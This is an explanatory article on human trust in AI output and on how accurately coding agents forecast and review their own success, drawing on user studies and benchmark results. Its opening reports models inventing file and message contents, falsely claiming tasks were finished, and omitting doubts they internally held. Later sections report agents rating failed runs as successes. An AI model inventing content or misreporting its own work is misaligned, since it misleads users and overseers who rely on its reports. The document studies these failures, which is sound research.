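A model that abstains less often can still become more honest in other ways. In automated tests of Mythos 5.1's behaviour, Anthropic found that it invented the contents of files and messages less often than earlier models, and less often falsely claimed to have finished a task. A benchmark of factual questions would not measure either improvement.

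Anthropic also had an automated investigator look for differences between the model's internal activity and what it wrote, using a tool that translates activations into plain language. In some cases, the translation indicated that the model was making something up or had considered a caveat important, but the reply did not mention this. These translations can be wrong. The researchers also started from transcripts that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the analysis cannot show how often a doubt goes unmentioned in ordinary use.

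## Why readers cannot tell the right claims from the wrong ones

Token probabilities, repeated answers and the model's internal activity all hold some information about whether an answer is right, but users normally see none of them. The developer in the coding session has only the agent's text and judges it with habits formed over years of listening to people.

### Cues that work better on people

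When people judge whether a colleague knows the answer, they take hesitation and vagueness as signs of doubt, and fluency, length and detail as signs of knowledge. These cues can mislead, but they are of some use because most people find it hard to talk fluently and in detail about something they don't know, and a colleague who bluffs risks embarrassment later.

Bayes' rule gives the value of a cue. The odds that a claim is true, after hearing the cue, are

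$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{false})}$$

A colleague who is right 80% of the time might hesitate over 10% of their true claims and 60% of their false ones. The odds that a given claim is true start at 4 to 1. If the colleague hesitates, we multiply those odds by 0.1/0.6, and the chance that the claim is true drops to 40%. If they don't hesitate, we multiply the odds by 0.9/0.4 instead, and the chance rises to 90%.

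The coding agent is also right 80% of the time, but it never hesitates. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the chance of being right stays at 80% for every claim. A developer who treats the agent's lack of hesitation like the colleague's will put 90% on all 20 claims. The developer is then overconfident by 10 points, and the AUROC is 0.5 because every claim gets the same confidence.

Detail misleads readers in a similar way. A person who gives the exact name of a library option has probably used it or looked it up, but a model can produce an invented name as easily as a real one.

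Training may have made these cues even less informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its token probabilities warrant. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training may reinforce length and detail whether or not the answer is right. Once a model has written an answer, it is also most likely to continue with text that supports it. The researchers did not test either idea, but they did measure the result.

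### The gap between model confidence and reader confidence

The main study had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated as the token probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and as the P(True) score for trivia.

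GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o mini on 63%.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations the models wrote by default. The table also includes a result from the second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence.

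| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
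| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between model and readers the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' ECE was at least about twice the model's, mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. On trivia, the calibration gap was small (0.024), but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three (0.188).

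The selection of questions may exaggerate readers' overconfidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, so a participant could reasonably expect it to do better than 63%. But overconfidence alone would not lower the AUROC.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling it made their results slightly worse.

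### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest explanations, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest style, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference between them. Both figures are lower than those in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the phrases of certainty regardless of the model's confidence, so the phrases often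 misled readers.

An explanation can also make people feel they understand the model itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### How readers respond to "I am not sure"

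Readers notice when a model expresses doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that, for all three models, readers were least confident in answers that said "I am not sure", more confident in those that said "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that said "I am sure". Hedges would therefore help readers if models used them where they were more likely to be wrong.

To estimate how much matched wording would narrow the gaps, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" matched 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" matched anything above 0.75. With matched wording, the discrimination gap shrank by about 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap shrank by about 70% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM 2. On trivia, readers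 were better calibrated than the model's internal confidence, perhaps because the model was underconfident there and readers tended to rate its answers higher.

These improvements are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which closes only 37% of the gap. On the other hand, no participant saw an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, and people who used one for weeks might learn to rely on its hedges more. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

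Matched wording did not help participants answer the questions, though. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. A hedge on the library option would be more useful to the developer in the coding session, who could check the documentation. But matched wording can only convey doubt that is present in the internal signal, so a model that would repeat an error every time with high internal confidence would still write "I am sure".

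### A newer test with a reasoning model

All three models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and no direct replication with current models seems to exist. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest. It used answers from DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, to questions from India's JEE Advanced exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

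Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers. The table shows the share of right and wrong answers that participants accepted as correct.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
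| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided version helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this as clearly as the researchers suggest. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart about as much as the two-sided version did. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, and the main text gives no significance tests, so a rise from 54% to 58% could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that every group accepted roughly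 half of the wrong answers, even when paid to catch them.

Participants also rated whether the material had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But their judgments were less accurate when they found it helpful, with 56% correct compared with 67%.

### From one right answer to the next

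Readers also judge a claim by what the model got right earlier. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise this way. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

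For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would make people revise. It predicted revisions with an AUROC of 0.81, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after someone saw a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

People seem to expect a model's abilities to go together as they do in people, and that expectation can be wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation raised their estimate of the chance of a correct answer to a plain arithmetic problem. But Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which position a player had after a series of swaps in a soccer team, but failed a nearly identical puzzle.

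A more capable model can give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Users of the second see it solve hard calculus problems and trust it with all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

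To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ for the person's belief that the answer will be right, each question scores

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much it matters to predict the model's failures. Someone who uses a model only when at least 90% sure of it has a weight of 9, which is also the penalty for a wrong answer under a confidence target of 0.9. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models for users who need only 50% confidence (0.569), but the worst for users who need 99% (0.379).

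At that level, however, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and the beliefs came from the small language model rather than directly from people. The reversal is therefore suggestive at best, and these models are long out of date. The evidence about how people generalise should remain valid for longer because it does not depend on any particular model.

In the coding session, the agent's diagnosis makes this kind of mistake easy to make. A colleague who traced the bug through three files would almost certainly know the date library well. The agent found the bug by reading the files but named the option from memory, so its correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the option is right.

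### Why a run of right answers lowers vigilance

The more accurate a model is, the more right claims it usually makes in a row before an error. A long run of right claims does not make the next one more likely to be wrong. If errors are independent, a model that is right 80% of the time makes an average of four right claims before each wrong one, and a model that is right 95% of the time makes 19. The chance that the ten claims just before an error were all right is 11% at 80% accuracy and 60% at 95%.

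Ten right claims in a row are a good reason to expect an eleventh if it is of the same kind. Under a standard rule of probability, a reader who began with no idea of the agent's accuracy should then put the chance at 11/12, or about 92%. That figure doesn't apply if the ten claims were about code the agent had just read and the eleventh is about a library option.

Interviews suggest that people check an AI tool's work less carefully once it has done well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. One said they examined a system's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Participants also checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low,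 and some did so on purpose. But several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

An error that nobody notices has the opposite effect, because the reader counts it as another success. The developer who believes the false claim about the server's configuration file will trust the next claim a little more because of it. Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones, but their participants knew which answers were wrong.

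Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Psychologists observed it in aviation and monitoring tasks long before language models existed. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which operators with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than operators with no aid, partly because they missed events when the automation failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Both conditions are common in programming, where a change that takes seconds to accept can take an hour to check.

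### Whether experts can tell

Most participants in the reading experiments were judging questions outside their field. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested people within theirs, asking 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program if a stated condition does not hold. Because assertions are short, some researchers have proposed that developers review them instead of reading all the code a model writes.

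In one example, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote an assertion for it. Whenever the function returns "true", the assertion checks that the list contains two different values closer together than the threshold.

The assertion requires two different values. This looks reasonable as a way to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it also skips any two numbers that are equal. For the list 2, 2 with a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly returns "true" and the assertion wrongly raises an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns "false".

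Each programmer saw ten functions, each with an assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Comments explaining the assertion did not help overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgments than good ones, but they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

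For a yes-or-no judgment, AUROC is the average of the two accuracies, which is about 0.62 here. Lay readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues scored only slightly lower, at 0.59 to 0.60, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. If the developer in the coding session judged the 20 claims equally well, they would accept about 12 of the 16 true claims and two of the four false ones, and question the rest.

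The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers deliberately included plausible wrong ones. Programmers in an online survey also have less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects. But Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar weakness when people worked with a coding agent directly. In their controlled experiment, 36 participants completed Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed the project's checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

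Expertise helps when it means already knowing the answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants said how familiar each problem was before they saw the model's answer. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, while the others did so about 47% of the time. The groups were small, but the difference was large. Feeling knowledgeable about a subject seems to help much less. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% with those who rated it below. For GPT-3.5, the first group had an AUROC of 0.600 and the second 0.579, with no evidence of a real difference.

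An expert can therefore catch errors about things they know, but can't recognise an error from the way a model writes it. The developer who set up the shop's server would probably spot the false claim about its configuration file, but might well accept the invented library option, because they didn't know what the library offered, which is why they asked the agent.

### How much developers trust AI output

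Many developers say their trust in AI output depends on being able to check it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 of the 30,903 responses included an answer to a question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
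| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds the four answers that express some trust to get more than 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is doubtful because the 2025 survey appears to have asked for a degree of trust or distrust. TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* reported that 46% distrusted AI results and only 2.5% of experienced developers highly trusted them. A developer who trusts only what they can verify might have chosen "distrust" in 2025 but counts as trusting in 2026.

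The respondents may also not be typical. Waters (2026) notes in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the 2025 survey recruited mainly through the site's own channels, so frequent users were more likely to take part. The same is probably true of the newer survey.

Trusting output only when it is easy to verify is sensible, but it works only if developers can tell when they have verified it. The participants who missed silent defects had usually checked the code in some way, and the project's own checks had passed. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who use AI mostly use it to write code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This is one reason for optimism, because developers are more likely to already know the right answer when they work in familiar code.

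## How well coding agents predict whether their work will succeed

A developer who can't check everything an agent produces might ask it how likely its work is to succeed. An accurate answer would help the developer decide which bugs to delegate, when to stop a run that is going badly, and which finished changes to review first.

### What a forecast for a whole task involves

A model answering a quiz question has to judge its confidence in only one answer. A coding agent may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the task fail, though an error message may let the agent find and fix it. To predict whether its work will succeed, the agent therefore has to estimate both how often it will make mistakes and whether anything in the session will reveal them.

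The agent must also predict the result of tests it can't see. Benchmarks usually hide the tests that decide whether a change succeeds, and a sensible fix can fail them if, for instance, they require a function name the task never mentions. In ordinary work, success may include things that no test covers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method whose prompts define success for each kind of task, because developers may differ on whether code must be clean and well documented.

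Kaddour and colleagues define the forecast as $P(\text{success} \mid I)$, the chance that an agent built on a certain model completes the task, given the information $I$ available at the time. That information grows from a task description to a partial run and then to a finished change. If the forecasts are calibrated, their average stays the same throughout:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{success} \mid I)\right] = P(\text{success})$$

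If an agent completes 30% of its tasks, its estimates of its chance of success should average 30% before, during and after the work. More information should only spread the estimates out, towards 100% for runs that will succeed and 0% for runs that will fail. An ideal forecaster's AUROC can't fall as information arrives, because the forecaster could always ignore the new information.

An agent can achieve a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, as Hathidara's agent mostly did, even if it cannot judge its own attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 for predictions made before any agent had started, using only fixed properties of each task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) instead compared good and bad attempts at the same coding task after the first 20,000 tokens. Its predictors scored between 0.49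 and 0.51 on both easy and hard tasks.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires 107 lines of changes across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all the tasks. The same models then estimated the chance of success under four conditions:

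- Before the work, an agent saw the task description and could read the project's files and history.
- During the work, an agent assessed the run so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, an agent reviewed the finished change, or patch, and estimated whether it was correct.
- In a second kind of review, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

None of the agents making the estimates could run the code or its tests, though a developer's own agent usually can. The results therefore describe only judgments made from reading.

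The table gives each model's actual success rate and its average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Review of the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
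| Bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, before and after the work. Across all models and methods, they put the chance of success at 70% or higher in 62% of their estimates for tasks that failed, and below 30% in only 11% of their estimates for tasks that succeeded.

The average estimates also changed between stages of the work, which would not happen if the estimates were calibrated. Claude's average should have stayed near 27%, but it fell from 64% before the work to 17% near the end, then rose to 61% when an agent reviewed the finished patch.

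Kaddour and colleagues call the drop in an agent's confidence as it works "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A developer who stopped runs when confidence fell would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed as well as some that were going to fail.

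The AUROC values are low throughout. The brackets show 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| 25% of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 50% of the way through | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 75% of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Review of the finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
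| Bug-finding review | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

For all three models, estimates made before starting a task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did. No single difference is statistically significant, and Gemini's is only 0.02. It is suggestive that all three differences point the same way, but the models attempted the same 100 tasks, so they are not three independent tests. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch brought no clear improvement. Even that is surprising, because the patch should be the best evidence of whether the task has succeeded.

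Gemini's rise from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work is the main sign that some mid-run doubt was justified, but it is based on only 22 successful tasks.

GPT's ECE was lower 75% of the way through its runs (0.19) than in bug-finding reviews (0.30), which Kaddour and colleagues describe as the best-calibrated method. But its AUROC at that point was 0.53, close to chance. The ECE was low because confidence had drifted down towards the true success rate in successful and failed runs alike.

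Brier skill was negative for every type of estimate the three models made before or after the work, meaning that each scored worse than stating the model's overall success rate every time. For example, giving every GPT patch a 35% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. GPT's ordinary reviews scored 0.40 and its bug-finding reviews 0.31.

### How a plausible patch misleads a reviewer

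One task involved qutebrowser, a web browser, and a new dark-mode setting in the engine that displays its pages. Before any code existed, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. The main risk it identified was getting the setting's exact name and value wrong, because it had no outside reference to check. Models often invent arbitrary details like these.

After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. The agent had judged the logic sound, noting that the patch added the new value, applied it only to the right version of the engine and handled an optional case.

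Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a finished patch anchors on how plausible it looks and pays less attention to what made the task difficult. In this case, the reviewer could not tell from the patch's good logic whether the setting's name was right, just as no one in the hypothetical coding session could tell from a plausible name whether the library option existed.

A second task was to fix search results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added one identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches by default. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, because the project handled similar identifiers the same way.

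The bug-finding reviewer followed the data one step further and found that another function builds the final response from its own list of fields. The patch had not added the identifier to that list, so users would never receive it even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

Two chosen examples can't show how often each kind of review works. The same paper opens with another fix that failed, this one for an authentication service. The ordinary reviewer gave it a 92% chance of success, and the bug-finding reviewer still gave it 85%.

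The reviewers might also have favoured code from their own model. To test this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

### Whether looking for bugs adds information

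Bug-finding prompts reduced overconfidence for every model. A model told to look for bugs might lower all its estimates by the same amount, which improves calibration if they were too high. Or it might find real faults and lower its estimates mainly for bad patches, which also improves discrimination.

Suppose that three of ten patches are correct and an ordinary reviewer gives each one an 80% chance of being correct. If the bug-finding reviewer gives each one 60%, overconfidence falls from 50 points to 30, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. If it instead gives the correct patches 80% and the faulty ones 50%, overconfidence falls to 29 points and the AUROC rises to 1.

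To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates dropped for correct and failed patches.

| Model | Drop for correct patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary to bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

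The prompt lowered GPT's estimates about equally for successful and failed patches, so it added no information about which had failed. Recalibrating the estimates from GPT's ordinary reviews corrected their average far more effectively, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates dropped more for failed patches, which suggests that their reviewers found some real faults. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so a larger study could overturn this result.

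Bug-finding reviews cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23, because the agents took nearly twice as many steps. They may still be worth the money because they can identify specific problems, a benefit the estimates don't reflect. The OpenLibrary reviewer named a specific function and a missing field, which a developer could confirm in a minute and which would be much more useful than "25%" alone.

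Recalibration takes fewer resources, but fitting a correction curve requires past results from the same agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined predictors trained on other agents' runs. For two agents, one built on GPT-5 mini and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, some of the predictors' probabilities remained off by a median of 11 to 14 percentage points.

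### Faults in the benchmark

SWE-bench Pro is a flawed measure of success. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description doesn't mention, so they reject working code, while others check too little and accept incomplete fixes. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved as described.

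If an unfair test rejects a working patch that a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success, the reviewer wrongly looks overconfident. But unfair tests would not explain the whole result even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had rejected working patches from every model on all 30. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, compared with estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. All three models would still be overconfident, although GPT and Claude only slightly.

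The real effect must be much smaller, because models surely got some of the broken tasks wrong and tests that check too little have the opposite effect. Newer models have also passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if 30% could never be passed. Some of those passes may not be genuine, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied fixes from the projects' own histories.

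The low AUROC values are more vulnerable to these faults. If the tests mark some patches wrongly, even a perfect reviewer will score below 1, and a fairly good reviewer's score will fall closer to 0.5. The reviewers may therefore have been somewhat better at judging code than their AUROC values indicate.

### Agents that forecast their own runs

In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would be judged on these estimates, not on their success at the task.

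For most models, the forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. AUROC, which measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures, was significantly higher for the final forecast than for the first in four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

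The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. It rose because the models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but as it caught up, it distinguished successes from failures less well. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work.

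By contrast, confidence fell during the work in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The wording of the questions may be one reason for the difference. Kaddour and colleagues asked the agent mid-run whether its approach was sound and whether it showed signs of confusion, which invites doubt. Barkan and colleagues asked only how likely the agent was to succeed with its remaining tool calls. The tasks and models also differed, so coding agents don't seem to consistently gain or lose confidence as they work.

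*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models outside coding, where they controlled agents that act in a physical environment. The models initially expected almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked. But they also became more confident in their judgments, and on average that confidence still exceeded their accuracy.

Barkan and colleagues also studied single-step tasks, asking Llama, GPT and Claude models whether they could solve each problem in BigCodeBench. They switched off the models' reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend,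 though several of their models made the distinction better than most Claude models.

In a third experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its program had worked, so it could learn from its failures. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose the problems so that every model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

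Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half. Its AUROC had not improved, but it was making better use of its existing ability to distinguish tasks it would solve from tasks it would fail. For example, a model that accepts only the half it is most confident about, and solves 60% of those, makes an average profit of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = $0.10 per contract offered.

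Other models kept accepting nearly everything. Their decisions were reasonable given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model estimated its average chance of success at over 50%.

### Forecasts for terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares two small models with a large one on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a system, process data or repair code. The small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, each have 9 billion parameters. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The large model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and is one of the strongest open models on these tasks.

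Each model read only the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. To measure the true chance, they had each model attempt every task up to 32 times. This is a better measure than the single attempt per task in most studies, because 50% is the correct forecast for a task that an agent solves half the time, but one attempt can show only success or failure.

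Adding the published overconfidence to each model's success rate gives its approximate average forecast.

| Benchmark and model | Actual success | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| TBLite: Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| TBLite: Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
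| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

On the easier benchmark, TBLite, the three models' forecasts are within 9 points of one another, but their success rates differ by as much as 31. GLM-5.2 is the least overconfident mainly because it succeeds more often. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but not by enough to match their success rates.

A model's forecast for a single task can be a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance that they would complete a task about authentication for a network connection. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

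On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. When it reviewed the records of those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. Here too, the model's forecast before seeing any work was more accurate than its later reviews.

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But it would have scored about 0.20 by predicting its overall success rate, 73%, for every task. Its forecasts were therefore about as useful as that constant prediction, and the small models' forecasts were less useful than predicting their own overall success rates every time.

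The models had some ability to tell which finished attempts had succeeded. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task and asked it to score them from the commands and outputs. On TBLite, an attempt picked at random would succeed 42% of the time. The attempt that GLM-5.2 scored highest succeeded 65% of the time, and the small models' top picks succeeded 54% to 55% of the time. A perfect reviewer would have reached 85%.

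This result is more hopeful than the one for patches, perhaps because the reviewers had different material. Reviewers in this experiment saw the results of the agent's commands, including error messages and test results, while those in the study by Kaddour and colleagues saw a patch and could not run anything. Information from inside the model may also help. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that, in small coding agents, probes of internal activity predicted the outcome of a run better than token probabilities did.

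### Better forecasts or more successes

Overconfidence shrinks when a model gets better at its work, even if its forecasts stay the same. An agent that always forecasts a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 40 points if it succeeds 35% of the time, and by 5 points if it succeeds 70% of the time. If it succeeds 85% of the time, it is underconfident by 10 points.

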